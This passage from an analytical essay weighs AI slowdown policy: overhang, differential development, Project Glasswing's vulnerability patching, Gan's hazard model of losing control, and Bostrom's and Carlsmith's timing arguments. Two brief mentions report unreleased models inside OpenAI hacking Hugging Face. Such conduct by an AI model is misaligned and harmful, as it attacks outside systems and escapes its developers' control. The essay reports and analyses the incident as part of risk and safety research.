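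Compute may keep growing while developers hold back, allowing them to train much larger models immediately when the slowdown ends. People in the field call this potential an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much more capable the top developers could quickly make their AI if they chose to and nobody stopped them. On that account, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. AI can then largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

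Suppose capabilities normally rise by one unit a month and become dangerous at 14 units above today's level. A 12-month pause begins today, and afterwards progress runs at four units a month until it catches up with the old trend. Dangerous AI then arrives after 15.5 months instead of 14, so the pause gains only 1.5 months, and all the progress from today's level to dangerous AI happens in 3.5 months instead of 14. If AI became dangerous at 6 units, the same pause would gain 7.5 months.

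Catching up after a pause moves time from the later stages to the earlier ones, though the danger arrives no sooner than it would have without the pause. The harm therefore depends on how much more valuable the later months are. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that they are much more valuable, because researchers limited to models such as GPT-4 or weaker would do worse alignment work, and a fast takeoff afterwards could concentrate immense power in one or a few AIs.

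*Against "argument from overhang risk"* answers that a pause would backfire only if the rebound were so fast that researchers ended up with less alignment progress at the same level of capability. That is possible but far from obvious. Because the delay is a direct effect of a pause and the rebound a secondary one, the essay puts the burden of proof on those who think the rebound outweighs the delay.

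There is little historical evidence for this worry. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases and initially found none. A follow-up on naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 found an apparent overhang in the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps in Italy's, but not in the other great powers' navies. Few of these technologies resemble AI, whose developers can switch a data centre from one use to another, so the record is weak evidence either way.

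Better methods can accumulate during a pause, as can chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. If that continued through a two-year pause, a developer would need only an eighth as much compute at the end to reach the same performance. But Carlsmith expects research to slow during a pause because developers would have less compute for experiments.

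The size of the problem depends on the kind of slowdown. OpenAI's lasted only weeks, so little could build up. Under the compute-share rule, a company that had used 5% of its compute for capabilities could multiply that share immediately if the government repealed the rule, without adding any chips. Lifting the rule in steps would reduce the jump. The AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements, whose collapse could release years of accumulated compute, so it has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute.

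### Should a careful developer slow down alone?

In 2023, Stein-Perlman applied his variables to several scenarios. He used "crunch time" to mean the period when dangerous AI is near, powerful models are available for research, and people understand the situation better.

| Who slows, and when | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone working on dangerous AI, equally | Great | Delays danger and lengthens crunch time |
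| One careful leading lab, now | Bad | Falls behind and can't slow the frontier later |
| All leading labs, now | Bad | Use up their lead too early |
| All leading labs, in crunch time | Great | Spend the lead when time is most valuable |
| US labs, under strong regulation | Good | Makes them safer, though foreign labs may overtake them |
| US labs, under a moratorium now | Bad | Brings in more rivals, with a rebound if it is short |
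| All countries, under a strong treaty | Great | Stops unsafe work everywhere, unless the treaty collapses |

If a careful lab slows down early and alone, it delays dangerous AI slightly, because other labs have less of its work to learn from. But less careful labs then build the dangerous systems, and the careful lab, no longer at the frontier, can't extend crunch time by holding back. On this view, the lab should stay ahead and use its lead to slow down later.

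The argument depends on the leaders being safer than their followers, which Stein-Perlman attributed partly to luck. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to assume that the leaders are safer. The argument also depends on timing. Stein-Perlman did not think crunch time had begun in 2023, but some forecasters now expect AI to automate coding in 2027, so slowing down today is less clearly a waste of a lead than it was then.

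Carlsmith uses "dropping out of the race" for a developer's decision to slow down even if it will fall behind, and he gives several reasons for doing so. The developer may think the risk of continuing is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will do it anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on others slightly, or want to follow the policy it would like every developer in its position to adopt. A leading company that gave up its position would also show that it meant its warnings, which might move governments more than another statement would.

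How much slowing down helps depends on what other developers do. In an example about two countries, Carlsmith supposes that extinction is 50% likely if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if the rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably prefer to hold back as well. A credible sign of restraint can therefore change what the other side wants to do, but not if that side denies the danger and would rush anyway.

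If a developer drops out of the race, whatever danger the remaining racers pose is still there. The developer can still publish safety research for them to use, and can spend a larger share of its resources on that research than a company trying to keep up. But it would have to do the research with weaker models than the racers have, and probably with less income.

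## What does it mean to speed up safety relative to capabilities?

A developer that has dropped out of the race can still publish safety research, but this doesn't delay anyone. The research buys time only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities. Much safety work speeds up both, so whether it buys time depends on the ratio of the two speeds.

In the earlier worked example, the leader reaches dangerous capability at month 18 and the safety methods are ready at month 27. Suppose safety work now runs *f* times as fast and the leader's capabilities work *g* times as fast. The leader arrives at month 18/*g* and the methods are ready at month 27/*f*, so they are ready in time if

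*f*/*g* ≥ 1.5

If capabilities work keeps its old speed, making safety work 1.5 times as fast is enough to finish it by the time the leader arrives. But if the same research also makes capabilities work 1.5 times as fast, the leader arrives at month 12 and the safety methods are ready at month 18. The leader then arrives with two-thirds of the safety work finished, the same share as with no extra research.

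The number of months between the two dates can shrink even when safety progress falls further behind relative to capabilities. A project that speeds up safety by 20% and capabilities by 25% narrows the gap from 9 months to about 8, but only because everything happens sooner. The leader arrives with 64% of the safety work finished instead of 67%. The shorter gap may still help if the danger accumulates each month the methods are missing.

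### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general strategy *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. He proposed it because he doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps in what order.

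Bostrom's term covers slowing some technologies as well as speeding up others, so speeding up safety is only half of it. He also considered advances that help attack and defence equally, and called them neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its enemies. That exception is an argument for giving responsible countries a lead, because the advance changes the gap between countries, not the balance between attack and defence.

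Bostrom used this reasoning to argue for developing superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, objects that getting AI first leaves less time to solve alignment, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese would slow all the risky technologies together, including AI, and continue safety work in the meantime. That way, delaying AI would not leave people to face engineered pandemics or nanotechnology without its help.

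Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea in an essay covered by Fortune (2023). His *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, favours technologies that protect better than they attack and that spread power widely. The reply he found most compelling was that superintelligence may be only a few years away, so people must also "slow down the bad". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answered that he would try legal liability first. If that was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

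### Why defences run on a slower clock

Technical safety and outside defences take time at different stages. A developer that has a better way to train or monitor its models can adopt it in weeks, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring in the summer of 2026. Only a few companies build frontier systems, so discovering a method that works usually takes longer than getting it adopted.

People often know how to defend against a threat, but many of them have to act to put the defence in place. Someone has to write a patch, and then every operator has to install it. A vaccine needs trials and factories. A new government agency needs a law, a budget and staff. Faster research shortens only one of these steps.

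Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a software flaw, 60 to write and test a fix, and 60 to get users to install it. Attackers need 60 days to find the flaw and 30 to build an attack. If both start together, users are exposed from day 90 to day 180. Now suppose both sides get an AI model that can find the flaw in one day and build the attack in another. Defenders finish on day 121 instead of day 180, but attackers are ready on day 2, so the exposure grows from 90 days to 119. To close the gap, defenders would need the model about four months before attackers get it.

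### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a head start of this kind. They got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

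Anthropic published the first results in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

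Progress was slower in open-source software, which much of the internet depends on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of flaws it has reported to maintainers, and a post on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserved the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
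| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public. Some of them fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably undercounted the patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded.

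By November, the 90-day window explained much less of the shortfall in patches. Every flaw in the May count was more than five months old, and even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. Some patches may have gone unannounced, and some reports may have been false alarms, since Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them straight to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. But overload was clearly a problem too, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

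There was another queue, for review, before reports reached the maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic says this human review is what limits the rate of reporting. A model that only found flaws faster would make both queues longer. Faster checking and patching would shorten them, though users would still have to install the patches.

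Companies that can fix their own code patch flaws faster. Customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. This is evidence for AI-assisted defence, but the patches didn't result from early access to Mythos.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the head start was worth less, because attackers could already use those other models. Anthropic's post cites outside testers who disagree, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Withholding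 them is normal while flaws are unpatched, and Anthropic has since published details of the flaws whose disclosure period has ended.

The head start is temporary. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to make wide use of a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after the project began. It also estimates that AI hacking abilities double roughly every five months, so defenders will need a new head start with each generation of models.

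### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

AI deserves less credit for discovering the flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account, which traces one of them to an outside security audit in 2024. Engineers then argued over how to fix it. They worried that a fix would break existing software, create new ways to crash servers, or require changes to many third-party extensions. The small security team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix, and nobody knew how an attacker could use the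 flaw to run code. Work stalled and restarted for months.

In August 2026, a review by AI companies finally drew serious attention to both flaws, and the patches followed about two months later. For the older flaw, the main benefit of AI was urgency, which got a divided team moving, but the delay had come from choosing and writing a fix. AI may well have discovered the other flaw.

Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches were out. Word of the flaws leaked a day before the planned announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack three days before that (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*), and several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*).

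Operators then had to install the patches. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it was in place. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, which stops an attack immediately but also stops the service. An up-to-date inventory of software would have helped these operators more than a better model for finding flaws.

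A secret head start also has a built-in limit. Developers can write a patch in private, but millions of users can't install it until it is public, and by then attackers can study it too. In the invented example, the last 60 days would always be public, however early the defenders got their model.

### Research that is both safety and capabilities

The ability to find software flaws can serve defence or attack, and much AI research is similarly dual-use. Anthropic has supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks that measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. This is safety research because a company needs to know how dangerous its model is before it can choose suitable safeguards. But if a computer can score the tasks, a developer can also use them to train a model to hack better through reinforcement learning. That model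 could in turn help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

Whether such a benchmark speeds up safety more than capabilities therefore depends on how developers use it, which an outsider may not be able to see. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. It thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to separate, partly because the company knows much more about its own work than the regulator does.

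The overlap between safety and capabilities work matters most when a government limits capabilities research. The group's minimum compute shares leave 5% of compute for capabilities, and the safety work is assumed to advance capabilities as much as that 5% does. Half of the effective effort on capabilities would therefore come from the safety share. If the overlap were twice as large, the effective effort would be three times what the rule nominally allows.

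### Publishing as the price of safety compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a way around the problem, inspired by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Compute would count towards the safety share only if the company published the code and results, or donated the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, without deciding what it was for.

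Companies would not want to use their production code and newest algorithms in experiments they had to publish, so safety researchers might end up studying systems unlike the ones that matter most. The group would therefore let researchers withhold some things agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, and auditors with access to the full records would make sure that any capabilities advances were published. This process would bring back some of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

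The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities. It would raise the share to around 25% once the rule was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Until then, the rule would guarantee only a small amount of safety research.

Publication also makes any capabilities advance available to foreign rivals. In Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader, this would increase diffusion, which shortens the lead. The AI Futures Project is also wary of this. It recommended publishing all AI research as part of an international agreement, but limited its domestic proposal to safety research. Publication would do less harm if Chinese companies would steal the research anyway.

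The group considers one alternative competitive with its own proposal. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would confirm its purpose and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the required share based on that estimate. Researchers could then work on the real systems, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which the group thinks is very difficult.

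### Making society harder to damage

IFP's August proposals also include measures to build *AI resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. IFP argues that better resilience could raise the threshold at which a slowdown becomes necessary.

IFP's largest proposal for software security is Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code. It would give AI security tools and free compute to defenders of critical infrastructure. IFP describes it as a more ambitious version of Glasswing, so it would face the same queues for checking and patching flaws unless much of the money went to that work.

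The Great Refactor would avoid part of the queue by using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws without anyone finding them one by one. Most of the flaws with public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, so the gain could be large. Translation would not have prevented the flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. That flaw, which could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank, lay in how the library checked certificates. Users would also have to install the translated software.

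IFP also wants AI companies to help harden cloud and IT providers that hold many passwords, because a break-in at one provider can expose thousands of its customers. Other proposals are to automate the search for intruders already inside a network and to let companies pool data about attacks.

Biology is harder for defenders because, according to IFP, attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can provide, while defenders mostly lack manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure. If so, faster AI progress would help attackers more. How much AI helps novices make biological weapons is still disputed. The measured effect was not significant in mid-2025, but models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

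IFP therefore wants to do the slow work before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so that it could detect even an unknown pathogen. The government would keep factories ready to make treatments and promise to buy drugs that work against many viruses.

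Respirators and clean indoor air can protect people from a new pathogen before scientists have identified it, while a vaccine can't be made until afterwards, even if a factory is ready. IFP recommends stockpiling respirators, running large trials of air cleaning with ultraviolet light and glycol vapours, and paying building owners to install the equipment.

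## How much safety does a month of delay buy?

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but that time only helps if they learn something from it. Delay can even add danger, because existing models keep running in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, using a model of a lab that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research.

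### Two sources of danger

Gan splits the hazard into two parts. *State hazard* is the monthly danger from running the lab's current model. The longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the lab advances, not how long the advance takes. As Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

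Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that lowers both parts:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

*h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the units gained per month. Whenever *S* grows by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves for the present model and every later one.

Adding up the hazard over all the months gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

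*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

When *H* is small, the probability of catastrophe is nearly equal to it. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of 11%. As *H* grows, the probability falls further below it, because the catastrophe can happen only once. If the probability is 75%, the chance of escape, e^(−*H*), is 0.25, so *H* is about 1.39.

In an invented example, running the current model has a hazard of 0.01 a month, and developing the next one takes six months and adds a step hazard of 0.10 in total. *H* is then 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, a 15% risk. If the lab takes twelve months over the same step and learns nothing about safety, *H* rises to 0.22 and the risk to 20%. A six-month pause before the step, again with nothing learned, has the same result.

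But if researchers steadily learn enough during the pause to halve the hazard by the end of it, the pause adds only 0.04 and the 0.16 that comes after it falls to 0.08, so the risk is 12%. A six-month pause can therefore raise the risk by 5 percentage points or lower it by 3, depending on how much researchers learn.

### Can safety research keep up?

Gan's main scenario follows the AI Futures Project's picture of the takeoff period, which begins when AI fully automates coding. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The leader can delay for 12 months, the estimated time its rival needs to catch up, so it has 30 months in all. A regulator also caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

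Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At this rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 94%. The hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to reach the cap.

A lab that spends the usual 5% of its compute on safety removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month, so halving that hazard takes about 8 months. Spending all its compute on safety, a 20-fold increase, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Half of the usual learning comes from things like studying the models its customers use, which takes no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of compute. Even at the faster rate, each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 of the 30 months.

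This margin requires a lab to spend all its compute on safety, which leaves none for development. It also disappears quickly if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the halvings would take 34 months. Below 57% of it, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a government that promised to meet both would not know whether it could.

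### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a plan called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late.

The plan relies on the growth of compute, which doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the lab has four times as much, so the capabilities research that would have taken half its compute now takes an eighth. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research for the remaining 18 months.

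This meets the cap if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that productivity and 2% at the assumed productivity. It would have been 75% at full speed.

This leaves customers without service for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13% of the value they would have received, because most of that value comes late, when models are much better and compute is plentiful. The loss would be 43% if full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the lab does, but a company without revenue for two and a half years would need somebody else to pay for the compute.

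Customers can lose less under the guarantee if the regulator knows that safety research is at least as productive as assumed. The lab then learns for 7.5 months, and during the replay it spends 21% of its compute on capabilities, 40% on safety and 39% on customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, but about half of the value over the first two years, and the risk is 8%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses under the guarantee, even if the research itself didn't improve.

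Timing matters as much as the amount of delay. Gan also simulated a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute to safety. This lab also uses a year of delay under the same cap, but its risk is about 65%, compared with 2% for the lab that learns first and gives all its spare compute to safety. The lab that starts at full speed spends many months at the cap, while the lab that learns first is far below it most of the time. A hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk.

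### When does a pause lower the total risk?

A pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the current model's state hazard continues. If the lab afterwards develops just as it would have done without the pause, Gan shows that the pause lowers the total risk only when

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month of the pause, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the current model's hazard per month at the moment the pause begins. The left side is the future danger that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the danger of waiting.

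In the invented example, *m* was 0.116, *A* was 0.16 and *w* was 0.01. A month of pause removed about 0.018 of future hazard and added 0.01, so it was worth taking. The pause would have been harmful if research had removed less than about 6% of the hazard each month.

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, the condition holds easily even with 5% of compute on safety. A month of learning removes 0.119 from the hazard ahead, and waiting adds 0.002. The benefit shrinks as the lab advances. From about month 16, such a pause does more harm than good, because by then the current model is very dangerous to keep running and little of the hazard is still ahead.

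The AI Futures Project prefers late months, partly because smarter AI can do more useful safety work. Gan tested this with a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety. Pausing immediately cut the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start did better. An immediate pause was still best when safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff period. Waiting helped meaningfully only when research sped up this way and half of the early knowledge also stopped working on the final models. Starting in month 9 was then best, with a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

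The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether lessons from weaker models still hold for stronger ones. Gan's main scenario assumes they hold completely, which is generous, since OpenAI's alignment gains with GPT-6 Astra did not carry over reliably even to GPT-6.1. But in the case Gan tested, a large loss of early knowledge made waiting only slightly better, so an early pause was still worth far more than none.

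### What the lab does with the freed compute

When a lab stops capabilities research, it can give the freed compute to safety researchers or to customers. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by 55 percentage points (about 4.6 per month) if the compute goes to safety researchers, and by 12 points (about 1 per month) if it goes to customers. Safety researchers learn 2.16 times as fast as usual when they get the compute. If customers get it, safety research has no compute of its own, and the lab learns at half its usual speed.

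The table shows the change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, for these pauses and three other policies. The risk at full speed is 75% in every column, and all the policies except the last use about a year of delay.

| What the lab does | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive | Useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses, with freed compute for safety | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
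| Pauses, with all compute for customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Keeps minimum compute shares | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Uses only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, without slowing | −29.1 | −14.9 | −7.4 | 0 |

The pause for customers is essentially the full temporary pause that the AI Futures Project suggests as a stopgap. Its advantage is that inspectors only have to check that no compute is training or improving models. A pause that allows safety research would also require them to check that the research really is about safety. Gan's figures suggest that the simpler rule gives up most of what a pause could achieve.

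The option in the last row involves no delay, yet it lowers the risk by more than twice as much as the pause for customers when research works as assumed. A developer that can't slow down because of its rivals can therefore still reduce the risk considerably if it is willing to serve its customers less.

If safety research is useless, minimum compute shares raise the risk because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. The rule about older models raises it more, because most of the time it adds comes late, when the models are most dangerous to run.

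An early pause lowers the risk even when researchers learn nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab afterwards gets through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.03 to *H* while the lab waits but saves 0.20 later, which lowers the risk by nearly 5 points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

People who worry about overhang fear this rebound. Gan counts it as a benefit because, in the model, a capability gain is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If faster gains are more dangerous, a useless pause could be harmful at any point.

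### Where the numbers come from

Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under a cap enforced by outside assessors, the number of frontier companies, and the year of delay the lead allows. Gan presents them as a worked example, not as estimates.

Gan also derived the productivity of safety research from the group's estimates. Gan assumed that the group's 40% risk was the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and calculated how much researchers would have to learn each month to produce it. The answer was 8.3%. At that rate, a year of research leaves 36% of the later hazard, so *H* falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% risk. The 2.9 months per halving is therefore partly a restatement of one group's guess, and it also depends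 on Gan's own assumptions about how learning grows with compute.

Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the starting risk were 25% and the cap stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the cap instead of 57. Reaching the cap would then take 3.6 halvings, or about 10.5 months at full effort. Gan instead tightens the cap in proportion to the starting risk, so the number of halvings stays at 5.8.

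### The cost in lives

Delay could lead to deaths as well as lost services. About 170,000 people die every day, and controllable superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If so, each month of delay would result in some 5 million deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asks when building it would be best for people alive today.

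In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for ever, which works out at about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

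which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical hopes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In the next version, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted from the moment a launch becomes possible:

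| Share of risk removed per year | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when progress is fast, because the work is soon done. It is often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves so little. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die before a launch that would have saved them.

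Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This favours a later pause than Gan's main scenario does, largely because Bostrom puts the AI risk at the launch. In Bostrom's basic version, a finished model adds no danger while it waits for deployment, whereas in Gan's version it poses a state hazard for as long as it runs. Unreleased models running inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, so Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a lab that runs its model during the pause. Bostrom's would suit a lab that could study the model in real isolation.

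### Replies to Bostrom

The 2.5% death rate is probably too high for short delays. Bostrom chose it because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live if their chance of dying never changes with age. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate in the same formula, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 9.4 years to about 20. Twenty years is an overestimate, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but considerably fewer of them would die during a short delay than the 2.5% rate implies.

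In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation ignores future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Many people alive today care about them, and few would accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't raise the question of consent.

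Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of existing people and doesn't support any particular policy. In 2003, he argued that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. In a discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote its surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration anyway. The reply was that existing people's interests may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is worth knowing what that part implies.

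The argument is strong on that narrower question, provided superintelligence would extend life so much. In that case, many people would die during a delay who could otherwise have lived much longer, and advocates of a pause have to show that its benefits outweigh this loss. The argument can't settle when to launch, because it leaves out most of what could be lost in an extinction.

### How much risk must a year of delay remove?

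Carlsmith includes future generations by giving civilisation its own death rate. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers apart from AI might carry about a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, or roughly 10% over a century. Safe superintelligence might remove those dangers, along with most causes of individual death.

The loss from a year of delay is therefore about 0.1% if we care about the survival of civilisation, and about 0.75% if we care about the lives of existing people. Carlsmith concludes that another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, and thinks this reduction would be quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

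That is a judgment about safety research, but it can be compared with Gan's scenario, in which a year's pause for safety removes 55 percentage points of risk and a year's pause for customers removes 12. Both are far above the threshold, in large part because the starting risk is 75%. If the same pauses cut the total hazard in the same proportions, they would remove about 4.2 and 1.4 points from a starting risk of 5%, and about 0.8 and 0.3 points from a starting risk of 1%. At 1%, the pause for customers would no longer save enough existing people to justify the delay, although it might still be worthwhile for the sake of later generations.

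The threshold could also move during a delay. Weaker AI might make biological attacks easier before defences catch up, which would make each year of waiting more dangerous. Carlsmith considers this the biggest doubt about the case for a delay of several years. But the years after superintelligence may still be dangerous, in which case hurrying towards it gains less than the simple calculation suggests. Weaker AI could also reduce disease and other risks during the wait.

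These figures assume that everyone slows down together and starts again at a sensible time. In Binder's earlier model, which makes a similar comparison, an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and someone who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. If safety researchers shared a method that halved the risk, such a person might launch sooner instead of waiting for the risk to fall further. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely.

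Carlsmith also criticises advocates who would restrain AI even when the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling. A total risk of 1% can't fall by a percentage point a year for more than one year. If a pause could end only with a formal proof of safety, it could continue long after each extra year had begun to cause more deaths than it prevented.

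## Does a lead over rivals make AI safer?

A year of safety research may be very valuable, but a developer with close rivals may not be able to take a year for it without losing its position. A common answer is that careful developers, or democratic countries, must stay ahead now so that they can slow down later. Carlsmith calls this later slowdown *burning a lead*. A party that is far enough ahead slows down on its own and spends more time on safety without falling behind.

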